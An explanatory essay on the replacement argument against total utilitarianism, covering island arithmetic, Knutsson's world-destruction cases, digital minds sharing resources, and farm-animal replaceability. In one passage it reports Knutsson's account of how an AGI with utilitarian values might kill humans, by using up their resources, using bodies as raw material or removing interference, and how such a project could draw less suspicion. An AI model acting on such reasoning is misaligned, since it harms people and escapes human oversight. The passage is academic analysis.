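# Killing a population and replacing it with happier people: scoring end states, transitions and histories

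## The puzzle and the three things that can be scored

The replacement argument is an objection to total utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available act results in a greater sum of well-being. Suppose someone could kill a whole population, painlessly and without warning, and put happier people in its place. The new lives would add more to the sum than the deaths took away, so total utilitarianism implies that the killing is right and that it would be wrong not to do it. Almost everyone thinks it would be mass murder. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes a 1984 statement of the problem by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, in which the new people are only as happy as those they replace, and gives other versions that involve the whole Earth. *A small critique of total utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version in which the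 theory makes it a duty to kill a billion people if doing so would create a billion and one. The puzzle is to work out what the theory leaves out. It might be something about the world after the killing, the killing itself, or the whole course of events.

Well-being means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The argument requires treating it as a number that can be added up across people and years, with zero marking the border between a life worth living and a life worse than none. Not everyone accepts that such numbers exist. The LessWrong post itself objects that utilities have no natural common scale. Dividing one person's utility function by a billion leaves it describing the same preferences, so any sum across people is arbitrary until somebody picks a method of comparison. If that is right, there is no sum and so no puzzle. But a better method of comparison would not reassure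 people who recoil from the killing, so it makes sense to grant the numbers and see where the theory goes wrong on its own terms.

The economist Amartya Sen divided utilitarianism into three claims, which Qizilbash (2021) sets out in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*. Sum-ranking is the claim that one collection of individual well-being levels is at least as good as another if and only if its total is at least as large. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Act-consequentialism is the claim that an act is right if and only if the resulting state of affairs is at least as good as the state any other feasible act would have produced.

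Each of these claims helps justify the killing. Under sum-ranking, it doesn't matter that the 8 units lost and the 9 gained belong to different people. Under welfarism, a killing matters only through its effect on well-being. Under act-consequentialism, the resulting ranking directly determines what one should do.

### Better, and what someone ought to do

That last step is easy to miss. Sum-ranking and welfarism only order outcomes from worse to better. Getting from that ordering to what anyone ought to do requires a further claim, and a philosopher can accept the ordering but want a weaker claim than Sen's.

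In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Torbjörn Tännsjö (2020) argues that a world of ten billion people with superb lives is worse than some far larger world whose inhabitants have lives barely worth living, a claim Parfit found impossible to accept. Tännsjö is a hedonistic utilitarian, for whom well-being is happiness. He first explains what he means by "better". If world A is better than world B, and he can produce only one of them, then he ought, all other things being equal, to produce A. Other things are equal when he can produce A without violating any normative constraint, for example, without killing innocent beings or breaking promises.

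Under this proviso, "the happier population would be better" does not imply "kill the present one", because if killing is the only way to get there, other things are not equal. It does not imply "do not kill" either. Anyone who wants a prohibition has to add it as a constraint and defend it separately. Tännsjö's own moral theory would not obviously supply one, since a utilitarian who refused to kill innocents even when killing would increase total happiness would no longer be a utilitarian. The proviso lets him judge which world is better without also judging the massacre that might bring it about.

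The same gap appears in another LessWrong post, *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*. Its author rejects total utilitarianism, but does not object to the view that nobody should turn a vast, dull world into a small, ecstatic one, because the change might involve killing many people. The author objects when neither world exists yet and total utilitarianism favours planning for the vast, dull one.

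Perhaps the happier world really is better, and the only problem with replacement is that nobody ought to kill people to bring it about. A commenter under the same post suggests testing this by removing the agent. Lightning kills someone, and a new person with a somewhat better life pops out of a rock. The commenter still thinks that something bad has happened on balance. Another reader replies that much of a person's value lies in other people's lives (a spouse, friends, work that nobody else will finish), so the newcomer would have to be much happier just to make up for the loss. The first commenter then imagines the same case with a hermit in the wilderness and reports the same intuition.

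Two people's reactions to a rock are not much evidence, but the test is a good one because Tännsjö's proviso does not apply to lightning, where nobody killed anybody or broke a promise. Someone who shares the commenter's reaction disagrees with the ranking of outcomes, and no constraint on action will remove that disagreement.

### An island with a hundred places

A numerical example shows what different ways of scoring measure. An island has room for 100 people. Its residents each have 40 years left to live, at 8 units of well-being a year. Possible successors would each live there at 9 units a year. Somebody has to choose among three courses of action, and well-being is counted over 80 years.

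Under KEEP, the residents live out their lives and other people at level 8 follow them. Under WAIT, the residents also live out their lives, but the successors arrive when the residents die naturally at year 40. Under KILL, somebody painlessly kills all 100 residents at the start, and the successors replace them at once. Nobody sees the killing coming, and no friends or relatives remain to grieve.

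The limit of 100 places matters because a resident's survival keeps someone happier out only when the island is full. If the island had spare room, the best course would be to leave the residents alone and settle the successors next to them. One of the commenters points out that, under total utilitarianism, having a child does not excuse a killing, because having the child and sparing the victim would have been better than either killing or doing nothing.

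An end state is the state of the world at some final moment, year 80 on the island, without any record of how it got there. A transition is one step from a state to the next, including the act that brings it about. Under WAIT, the transition consists of the natural deaths and the arrivals at year 40, and under KILL, it consists of the killings and the arrivals at the start. A history is the whole sequence of states and acts. A score is the number a theory or an agent gives to any of these in order to choose between acts.

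The simplest score for the end state is the islanders' well-being in year 80. The simplest score for the history is total well-being over all 80 years.

| | KEEP | WAIT | KILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 40 | 100 people at 8 | 100 people at 8 | 100 people at 9 |
| Years 41 to 80 | 100 people at 8 | 100 people at 9 | 100 people at 9 |
| Well-being in year 80 | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Sum over the history | 64,000 | 68,000 | 72,000 |

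To treat the end states of WAIT and KILL as alike, we stipulate that the end-state score depends only on how many people there are and how much well-being they have. The score ignores people's ages and the graves that a real island would have. By year 80, successors have been on the island for 40 years under WAIT and 80 years under KILL, so a visitor might guess from their ages which course the island had taken.

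Writing about justice in property holdings, Robert Nozick objected to what he called current time-slice principles. As Schmidtz (2012) explains in *Nozick*, these principles assess a distribution at a given moment. The year-80 score similarly assesses the island only as it is in that year, so two islands that are alike in year 80 get the same score.

### What the sums do with the killing

In year 80 both WAIT and KILL score 900, so an agent who goes by the end state alone has no reason to prefer one to the other. Choosing a later final moment does not help, since from year 40 onwards the two islands have the same number of people at the same level. Choosing an earlier one makes things worse, because KILL can then score highest. In year 20 it scores 900, while KEEP and WAIT each score 800.

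The sum over the history counts every year, and it still puts KILL first, 4,000 units ahead of WAIT. So KILL doesn't come first merely because the end state is scored at year 80, when the residents' lost years are already over.

The sum includes what the residents lose. Each loses 40 years at 8 units a year, or 320 units, so all 100 together lose 32,000, and those units are missing from KILL's total. But over the same 40 years the successors gain 36,000 units that they would not otherwise have had, so KILL's total is 4,000 higher.

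None of this depends on the particular figures. Let the island have $n$ places, let the residents have $T$ years left at level $r$, let the successors live at level $s$, and let the accounts run for $H$ years, with $H$ longer than $T$. Then

$$\text{KILL} - \text{WAIT} = nsH - \big(nrT + ns(H-T)\big) = nT(s-r).$$

The length of the accounts does not affect the result, which is positive whenever $s$ is greater than $r$, however slightly. With successors at 8.01 instead of 9, KILL still scores 40 units higher. When $s$ equals $r$, the two courses tie. This is the case in Jamieson's version of the argument, where the utilitarian has no objection to the killing but no duty to do it either. Awkwardly, the advantage of killing the residents now grows with the number of years they have left.

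The gap between KEEP and WAIT is also 4,000. Going from KEEP to WAIT means only that different people come to the island after the residents have died, which many would call harmless or even kind. Going from WAIT to KILL means killing a hundred people. Measured by the sum over the history, the two changes are improvements of the same size.

A total utilitarian could object to how the history has been added up. One reader of *A small critique of total utilitarianism* argues that the theory adds up the values of lives, but its defenders need not value a life by adding up its moments. They can also count how the moments fit together, for instance whether later ones fulfil hopes held since youth. On that account, a resident killed halfway through a project loses more than 40 years at level 8. This is a fair point, and it could reverse the verdict here. KILL leads by 40 units per resident, the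 value of five years of a resident's life, so it loses its lead if an interrupted life is worth at least 40 units less than the sum of its years. But successors at level 10 would double the lead, and successors at level 20 would raise it to 480 units per resident. As long as the extra loss has some fixed size, the objection only raises how happy the successors must be before killing becomes right under the theory.

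### Putting the act into the outcome

Sen's own way of describing outcomes at first looks like it might do better. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that a person's preferences may reasonably depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. He also distinguished "culmination outcomes", which are final results without the actions and processes that led to them, from "comprehensive outcomes", which include those actions and processes. In an example from his later work, as Qizilbash reports it, a presidential candidate wants to win the election and to win it fairly. Two victories with the same vote count are the same culmination outcome, but if one was stolen, they are different comprehensive outcomes.

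A culmination outcome is close to an end state, and a comprehensive outcome is close to a history. Qizilbash uses the distinction to clear up confusion about whether Sen is a consequentialist, a label Sen thought hardly worth arguing over. Qizilbash calls a view "narrow" if it considers only culmination outcomes and "broad" if it excludes nothing that belongs to comprehensive outcomes. In the island case, a broad view can take the killings into account. WAIT and KILL are different comprehensive outcomes because only KILL contains a hundred killings.

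They can still get the same score. Suppose a total utilitarian accepts the comprehensive description, including the killings, and applies welfarism to it. Only the well-being in the history counts towards its goodness, so the hundred killings get no weight of their own and the total is still 72,000. Similarly, for the candidate who wants to win fairly, including fraud in the description of the result matters only because the candidate cares about fraud.

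A score can give weight to the route, since, as *A small critique of total utilitarianism* notes, the axioms of expected utility theory don't restrict what an agent values. The post gives an example in which nobody dies but the right choice still depends on who already exists. If a poorer population already existed, it might be right to share wealth with it, even if that meant losing the last copy of the film *Akira*. Someone can believe that and still oppose creating the poorer population, because the film would then be lost.

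The same thought applies to the island, where the residents already exist and the successors do not. A score could give weight to that fact, to the act of killing, or to the difference between losing a life and never having had one. Each of these would put WAIT above KILL if the weight were heavy enough, but they can give different results in other cases. For example, a score that penalises only acts of killing subtracts nothing when lightning kills residents. Scoring the history instead of the end state makes it possible to include all three considerations, though the plain sum over the history uses none of them.

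## Killing everyone on Earth and replacing them

Philosophers have argued about killing everyone on Earth since the 1950s. Their first target was a different theory, negative utilitarianism, which is the view that the only thing anyone ought to do is minimise suffering. A dead planet contains no suffering, so it seems to follow that anyone who could painlessly kill everybody ought to do it. Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument. The earliest version he cites is from 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own form of consequentialism, in which some evils are so bad that no amount of good can make up for them.

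*Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (Petersson 2009) describes the moral theory in Hedenius's book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). On this theory, an act is a duty if and only if it has better effects than anything else the agent could do, and familiar moral rules are only rules of thumb. Even the rule against murder is only roughly right, because in rare situations refraining from murder has worse effects than committing it. But Hedenius also held that we must give up any norm that turns out to have inhuman consequences. Killing all of humanity to end the worst suffering looks like one of his rare situations, but it also looks like an inhuman consequence.

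The argument appeared in English three years later in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with the aim of the least avoidable suffering for all. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. The people now alive would certainly suffer a little before they died naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart assumes that we would think using the weapon wicked.

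Popper had two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who blows up the world presumably violates both. Smart didn't think they would rescue Popper's view. He argued that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and no misery would follow if everyone were dead.

Smart wrote that a utilitarian can call the ruler wicked because the destroyed lives would probably have contained happiness. That works against Popper, but it gives a total utilitarian a reason to spare the present population only if nobody can supply at least as much happiness another way, and happier replacements would do so. In a footnote, Smart also mentioned the idea that conscious experience is so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found the metaphysics of this odd. Replacement meets that concern too, since the new people are also unborn and will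 have conscious experiences.

Killing everyone also removes the side effects that usually count against a painless murder. Smart lists the grief of the victim's family, the loss of a breadwinner, and the chaos in a society that has no rule against murder, all of which require survivors. So a utilitarian who worries about the bereaved has a reason to kill whole families instead of individuals, then whole communities, and finally the species.

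Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, called the objection to total utilitarianism the "Replacement Argument". In the passage Knutsson quotes, Jamieson reports that many philosophers had rejected the theory because of this argument and the Repugnant Conclusion, a claim about vast populations that Tännsjö accepts but Parfit could not accept. Jamieson's replacements are exactly as happy as the people killed, so the killing is merely permissible under the theory, whereas it becomes a duty in the later version, where a billion and one people replace a billion.

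According to Knutsson, academics hardly mentioned the replacement argument after 1984 but kept citing the destruction argument. He adds that several of those who endorsed the destruction argument were sympathetic to another form of consequentialism, usually traditional utilitarianism, in which happiness and suffering count equally. They treated the massacre as a reason to prefer their own theory. Knutsson argues against that preference in his paper, which he first put online as a draft (Knutsson 2017).

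### Five ways to kill everyone

Knutsson compares two criteria of right action. In his version of negative utilitarianism, an act is right exactly when no other available act would leave less total negative well-being. What he calls traditional utilitarianism is total utilitarianism, with well-being understood as positive minus negative. He then collects five cases from earlier writers and renames most of them. In each case, the theory in the last column implies that the killing would be right.

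| Case | What someone can do | Theory it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative utilitarianism |
| Paradise with Suffering | Instantly and painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief | Negative utilitarianism |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth, when the future sum of well-being would otherwise be negative | Traditional utilitarianism |
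| Suboptimal Earth | Kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with new beings, making the future sum of well-being greater | Traditional utilitarianism |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total | Traditional utilitarianism |

The two theories rank the outcomes in this invented example differently. Suppose that Earth's future, if nobody interferes, contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. Killing everyone without replacing them leaves no happiness or suffering. Killing and replacing everyone gives 200 units of happiness and 80 of suffering.

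| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 200 | 80 | 120 |

A negative utilitarian, who looks only at the middle column, would kill everyone, while a traditional utilitarian, who looks at the last column, would kill and replace everyone. Neither column counts the killing itself. If killing without replacement is impossible, the negative utilitarian would leave the world alone, because 40 units of suffering are better than 80, but the traditional utilitarian would still kill and replace everyone.

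Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise are the two replacement cases, and it helps to see them as full arguments. Suboptimal Earth goes like this:

1. An act is right if and only if no available act results in a greater sum of well-being.
2. Someone can kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with new sentient beings, such as genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines.
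3. Doing this would result in a greater sum of well-being, perhaps only slightly greater, than any other available act.
4. So killing and replacing everyone would be right.
5. But killing and replacing everyone would be wrong.
6. So the first premise is false.

Suboptimal Paradise has the same structure:

1. An act is right if and only if no available act results in a greater sum of well-being.
2. The world has become a paradise, and nobody in it suffers.
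3. Someone can kill everyone there and replace them with other beings, which would result in a greater sum of well-being, perhaps only slightly greater, than any other available act.
4. So killing and replacing everyone would be right.
5. But killing and replacing everyone would be wrong.
6. So the first premise is false.

The premises about what someone can do are stipulations in both arguments, so a utilitarian can't reject them as false and can only question whether they describe a possible case. The third premise has to be this strong because if there were room to settle the new beings on another planet, killing might not be the best option, just as it would not be on an island with spare places.

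In Suboptimal Earth, someone defending the replacement can point out that it ends the present population's famine, disease and torture. The second argument, Suboptimal Paradise, removes this defence because nothing is wrong with anyone's life. The new beings don't have to be happier individually, since a few more of them at the same level of wellbeing would also increase the total.

Knutsson concludes that arguments from killing everyone, with or without replacement, are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so they are no reason to reject the negative theory in favour of the traditional one. Someone who prefers the traditional theory must rely on another argument or explain why these arguments count less against it. Knutsson does not take the final step in either argument, and his conclusion leaves open that both theories are false.

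He expects the result to carry over to prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. He thinks it could even extend to theories that are only partly consequentialist. Suppose a theory values both beauty and well-being, and holds that courage is a virtue people should have whatever its results. Someone might be able to destroy the world, in a way consistent with a courageous character, to make room for a more beautiful one with more well-being, and the theory would apparently imply that they should.

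### Could the killing be acceptable?

Utilitarians have long had to answer objections about smaller killings, such as a doctor killing one patient to save five others with the organs. Knutsson asks whether any of three standard replies works better for traditional utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism. The first is that the killing is less objectionable than it seems, or at least less objectionable than the alternatives.

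A traditional utilitarian might say that the killing is right only in special circumstances, when it maximises the sum. But the negative theory doesn't always favour killing everyone either, as the numbers above show. The traditional utilitarian might then say that the traditional theory favours killing in fewer circumstances. Knutsson replies that nobody has explained how to count possible scenarios, and without a method of counting, "fewer" has no clear meaning.

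That seems right about counting, but we can still ask which killings are worse. In Paradise with Suffering, everybody may be happy, know that a mild headache is coming, and want to go on living anyway. The negative utilitarian kills them all to prevent the headache, and nobody replaces them. In Suboptimal Paradise, a flourishing world follows the killing. Someone could reasonably reject both killings and still find the first worse.

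Knutsson argues for the opposite view. He says that the killings people find least objectionable are those that prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill, or an army kills to prevent more violence. Bringing about more happiness does not seem to him a sufficient reason for so serious an act. Partly for this reason, he finds the implications of traditional utilitarianism more objectionable than those of negative utilitarianism.

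In his examples, the vet kills the animal for the animal's own good, and the police officer kills the person who is the threat. But Smart's ruler kills billions of people who threaten nobody and mostly want to live. The examples do suggest that preventing harm is a better reason to kill than adding happiness is. That supports Knutsson's comparison, but it doesn't make the ruler's act any more acceptable.

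The comparison also changes if nobody does the killing. Suppose an asteroid instantly and painlessly kills everyone in Paradise with Suffering. Someone who ranks outcomes only by how little suffering they contain has to think this is an improvement. If an asteroid kills a population and the happier beings of Suboptimal Earth replace it, a traditional utilitarian has to think the same. Many people would probably find the first claim harder to accept, and the negative utilitarian could not avoid it by adding a rule against killing. Knutsson deliberately sets this sort of objection aside and concentrates on the act of killing, not on whether negative utilitarianism gives too much weight to suffering in general. So his result doesn't rule out rejecting negative utilitarianism for how it ranks outcomes.

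Another defence of the negative theory is that the loss would be small, because life on Earth is so bad. Knutsson cites ratings of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals by F. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, an animal welfare expert, on a scale from -10 to 10. Both rate caged laying hens very low (-8 from Norwood, -7 from Shields) and cows raised for meat above zero (6 and 2), but they disagree about chickens raised for meat (3 and -8). Knutsson describes the ratings as judgement calls and considers Norwood's too optimistic. He also argues that most wild animals fare badly, since many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young.

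If he is right about this, traditional utilitarians also have a problem. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that sentient beings are inevitably, or mostly, more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that even if present beings were happy on the whole, killing everyone would still maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. If that sum includes hens, fish and wild animals, Traditional Utilitarian Elimination may describe the actual world.

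Knutsson also has a more radical defence, which is that positive well-being does not exist and never will. When he examines his own experience, including what people usually regard as the high points of life, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. He grants that others describe their experiences differently, and suspects the disagreement is partly about what to call positive.

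If he is right, there is no happiness to count, so maximising happiness minus suffering is the same as minimising suffering. The two theories then agree about every act, including Elimination, and Suboptimal Paradise could never arise, because no replacement could have more well-being than people who don't suffer. This removes the replacement problem for traditional utilitarians but gives them all the problems of the negative theory. A negative utilitarian could instead accept that happiness exists but deny that it has any moral weight, which keeps the two theories distinct.

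Some utilitarians will accept that killing and replacing everyone would be right. They can argue that our horror of killing evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, whether or not it tracks anything that matters, and that a theory built on good general principles shouldn't have to match it. They may also think that only experiences matter, and that it makes no difference whose they are. On that view, ending one stream of experience and starting a better one is no worse than letting the first one improve. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it also gives up the world destruction argument, because it relies on the same horror of killing.

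Knutsson considers whether a hopeful picture of the successors might make the killing more acceptable. Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity stepping aside for happier beings, though not, as far as Knutsson knows, of killing anyone to bring that about. Knutsson replies that a negative utilitarian could similarly appeal to a picture of future torture far worse than anything in the past.

### Would it ever be the best thing to do?

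The second reply is that killing everyone would hardly ever be optimal in real life. Knutsson counts the case as arising if even one agent is ever in a situation where killing everyone is both possible and optimal according to the theory. He thinks this is about as likely for killing without replacement on the negative theory as for killing with replacement on the traditional one. He leaves the question open, but says that anyone who thinks the traditional theory is safer in practice needs to explain why.

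Some practical reasons against killing everyone apply to both theories. Anyone with goals has strong reasons to compromise with people who have other aims, and killing them all rules that out. Another argument comes from a non-causal decision theory in which agents treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of others who are relevantly like them. In a very large universe there may be many such agents, some with very different values. If I decide to kill everyone on my planet because my values favour it, I should think it a little more likely that agents elsewhere are doing things I would find terrible. The increase in probability may be modest, but with enough agents and high enough stakes, the expected harm could outweigh the benefit of the killing. Knutsson thinks this helps both theories equally.

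Other considerations apply mainly to negative utilitarianism. If humans died out, more wild animals could take their place, with nobody to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. If humans survived, they might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle regions of space that crueller aliens would otherwise take. But they might also spread suffering across space, in which case their extinction would prevent a great deal of it. A negative utilitarian who is unsure which of these is more likely has no clear reason to press the button.

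Knutsson doubts that killing everyone would be much easier than killing everyone and also creating a happier population. He argues that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. He quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik, who thinks the most likely cause of complete extinction is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level intelligence in a wide range of areas. An AGI that killed everyone might then expand into space to get resources for its goals, creating vast numbers of sentient beings in the process. So the most feasible way of killing everyone may also be the one most likely to lead to replacements.

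A negative utilitarian has a reason not to use AGI to kill everyone on Earth, because the beings that replace them might suffer on an astronomical scale. A traditional utilitarian might welcome the new beings. Knutsson describes several ways an AGI with roughly traditional utilitarian values could kill people. It might ignore them and use up the resources they live on, use their bodies as raw material or fuel (for instance, to colonise space faster), or kill them to stop them interfering with its plans.

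He does not conclude that traditional utilitarians should build such a system. If it failed, it could prevent vast amounts of well-being or create vast amounts of suffering, so he finds it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach to AGI is best on their theory. But he thinks one could argue that some future agent will be confident enough about how an AGI would act to make the killing optimal. He adds that a negative utilitarian could argue that developing an AGI looks less suspicious than developing a pathogen, because an AGI is more likely to have features that seem beneficial, so the traditional utilitarian would run less risk of getting caught.

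It's hard to know what probabilities to attach to any of this, and Knutsson says that comparing the theories properly would take a more detailed analysis of AI scenarios. A more basic weakness of the reply is that a criterion of right action is supposed to cover every act someone could perform, including ones nobody ever will. If utilitarians may dismiss a case because it is unrealistic, negative utilitarians may dismiss Smart's ruler too. Smart himself called the example fanciful, though he added that it was unfortunately less so than it would once have seemed.

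### Could a good utilitarian refuse?

The last of the three replies comes from indirect act-utilitarianism, which Knutsson associates with R. M. Hare. People who try to calculate the best act each time make mistakes and deceive themselves, and others learn not to trust them. People will probably do more good if they train themselves to follow ordinary moral rules and become the sort of people who could not commit a massacre. On this account, a good utilitarian would refuse to kill everyone.

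Knutsson's main answer is that the refusal doesn't change what is right. Indirect act-utilitarianism keeps the act-utilitarian criterion and only adds advice about how to live up to it. If killing and replacing everyone would maximise well-being, then on this theory a person of excellent character who refuses to do it acts wrongly, though the refusal may be excusable or even praiseworthy. In Petersson's account, Hedenius likewise treats the rule against murder as a useful guide but holds that breaking it is right whenever the results are better.

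It also doesn't follow that everyone should have such a character, because the best dispositions vary between people and over time. Knutsson argues that when vast amounts of well-being are at stake, it would probably be best for at least one person, perhaps a president, dictator or corporate leader, to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. And if the theory allows people to calculate on some occasions, a choice about the future of all life is likely to be one of them.

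A utilitarian could respond that being prepared to kill everyone is itself dangerous. Other people can often tell when something is wrong with a person, and they would be less likely to help someone who is open to killing everybody. That is a sensible reason for most people to rule the act out. But, as Knutsson points out, a negative utilitarian can give the same reason, so the appeal to character doesn't favour either theory.

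### Leaving a share for the people who exist

Another response comes from contractarianism, the view that morality consists of terms that people with different values could agree to live by. Nobody who expects to be killed would agree to a rule that lets others kill them for the benefit of happier strangers. Someone who finds both contractarian and utilitarian ideas plausible can say that the contractarian objection is far stronger than the utilitarian case for replacement. That may well be right, but it is a reason not to be a pure utilitarian. A pure utilitarian can use only the practical part of contractarianism, which is that people who bind themselves not to attack others can expect more cooperation in return.

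The contractarian objection is even stronger because leaving existing people alone would mean giving up very little. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a very powerful AI did whatever was morally best, and this turned out to be converting all available matter, including human bodies, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggests making an exception for a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people could flourish. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be available for hedonium.

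Carl Shulman and Bostrom quantify the proposal in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They consider digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, and compare three policies: giving humans everything, giving the digital minds everything, or giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On a total utilitarian view, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. For humans, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

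This doesn't get a strict total utilitarian out of the replacement argument. Suppose that well-being is proportional to resources. Let $V$ be the total if the new beings get everything, $v$ the total if existing people and their descendants get everything, and $\varepsilon$ the share reserved for existing people. Then replacing everyone beats sharing by

$$V - \big((1-\varepsilon)V + \varepsilon v\big) = \varepsilon(V - v),$$

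which is positive whenever $V$ is greater than $v$. A tiny $\varepsilon$ makes the advantage a tiny fraction of the total, but an act that produces 99.99 per cent of the greatest possible sum is still wrong if another available act produces all of it. The absolute amount needn't be small, either. A whole galaxy could presumably support far more happy beings than now live on Earth, so by the theory's own measure sparing humanity a galaxy might cost more than everything that eight billion people will ever enjoy. For a total utilitarian the universe is a much bigger island, and it is just as full.

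Sharing does much better when nobody knows who will end up in control. Suppose one side wants to keep everything for humans, the other wants to give everything to the new beings, and the first outcome is worth almost nothing to a total utilitarian compared with the second. A total utilitarian should then prefer the 99.99 per cent share to a fight unless the chance of winning is above 99.99 per cent. The other side should prefer its 0.01 per cent, worth 90 per cent of what it wants, unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning. Both sides can't be that confident unless one of them is badly mistaken, so there is usually a bargain that both should accept.

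But suppose that a dictator has complete control of Earth and can kill and replace everyone, perhaps sparing a few allies. The other inhabitants cannot resist, so the dictator no longer needs to bargain with them. There may still be practical reasons for restraint. The dictator might be living in a simulation run to see how its inhabitants behave. Dictators on other planets might be making similar choices for the sake of other values. Aliens might arrive later and refuse to deal with a mass murderer.

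These possibilities might or might not make the killing suboptimal. That depends on difficult questions about cosmology and decision theory, and a new discovery could change the answers. Hardly anyone who thinks the massacre would be wrong needs those answers to reach that judgment. Other people certainly have good reason to keep such a dictator from gaining power, and to act early, but this doesn't settle whether the dictator's act would be right.

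The dictator doesn't have to be a utilitarian either. The utilitarian criterion applies to acts regardless of who performs them or why. If a dictator who has never heard of the theory kills everyone out of hatred, and this happens to lead to a happier population than any other available act would have, the dictator has acted rightly according to total utilitarianism.

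## Killing a farm animal and raising another

Farmers routinely replace the animals they send to slaughter. A farmer sells one pig and spends some of the money on raising another. There is room for the new pig only because the first is gone. Defenders of meat eating have long claimed that this does the animals no harm. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that people are better off for eating animals and the animals are "never the worse" (quoted in Delon, *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, 2016). He thought that animals don't dread their deaths long in advance, and that slaughter is usually quicker and less painful than a natural death.

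The essayist Leslie Stephen went further in 1896. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, because without that demand there would be no pigs. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) explains that, on this view, meat eaters are responsible for an animal's death but also for the existence of other animals, which nobody would breed if nobody ate meat. R. M. Hare, who taught Singer at Oxford, found the comparison sensible. According to Delon, Hare said he would rather live as a trout on a small English fish farm than live as almost any wild fish or not live at all.

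Henry Salt, an early English campaigner for animal rights, called this reasoning "the logic of the larder". He argued that if a fairly happy life excused slaughter, it would excuse almost anything people did to animals they had bred for the purpose, and the same excuse would have to apply to human beings. The Prindle Institute (2022) makes the same point about breeding people to sell as slaves, and quotes the reply Salt imagined a pig giving a philosopher: "though thou hast not spared my life, at least spare me thy sophistry." Salt also thought that nobody could sensibly compare existing with never existing. Although someone who exists may be glad of it, an animal that never exists misses nothing. Salt (1928) concluded in *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to *The Spectator*, that our duties to animals begin at their birth.

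The point about slavery seems to refute Stephen's argument. Even if a pig benefits from being born, it doesn't follow that the farmer may kill it. Hare's trout might be glad to have lived and still prefer not to die.

But Stephen's defenders can change the argument so that the next pig's life makes up for this pig's death. This is the replaceability argument, which Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, states roughly as follows:

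1. If killing an animal with a good life ahead of it leads to the creation of another that would not otherwise exist, and the new life is at least as good as the one lost, then the killing is permissible.
2. Killing this animal would have that result.
3. So killing this animal is permissible.

The argument assumes that the killing is painless, and it applies at most to farms whose animals have good lives. It doesn't apply to factory farms, where, as Singer says, animals are so crowded that their lives seem more of a burden than a benefit to them.

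Suppose a sty has room for one pig. If the farmer lets the first pig live, it will have ten years at 5 units of well-being a year, or 50 units. If the farmer instead kills and replaces the pig every year, ten pigs will have 5 units each over the same period, which is also 50. Either way, the sty contains one pig at level 5 in year ten. The end state and the sum over the history are therefore the same in both cases, even though the first pig loses 45 units when it is killed.

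### The total view and the prior existence view

Singer distinguishes two utilitarian views about whose well-being counts. The total view, or total utilitarianism, counts the well-being of beings who would not otherwise exist. On the prior existence view, people should do the best they can for beings who already exist or will exist regardless of the decision.

On the total view, the two ways of running the sty are equally good, so the farmer may kill the first pig. If the farmer can't afford to keep any pig without selling pork, the only alternative is an empty sty, and slaughter is better on the total view. On the prior existence view, the first pig's 45 units count but not the later pigs' 45, because those pigs will exist only if the farmer kills the first one.

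Critics of the total view say it treats animals as receptacles for well-being, so that breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can go into another. Singer uses this metaphor himself but warns against taking it too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist apart from the being that feels it.

In the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer agreed with Salt. Delon reports that he changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), under the influence of Derek Parfit. In one of Parfit's cases, two women each risk having a child with a disability that makes life worse, though still worth living. The first is pregnant and can prevent the disability by taking a pill. The second hasn't conceived yet and can prevent it by waiting three months, in which case she will have a different child. Neither does. Parfit and Singer think that both women acted equally wrongly.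 But only the first woman's child can complain that she would have been better off if her mother had acted differently, because the second woman's child would never have existed.

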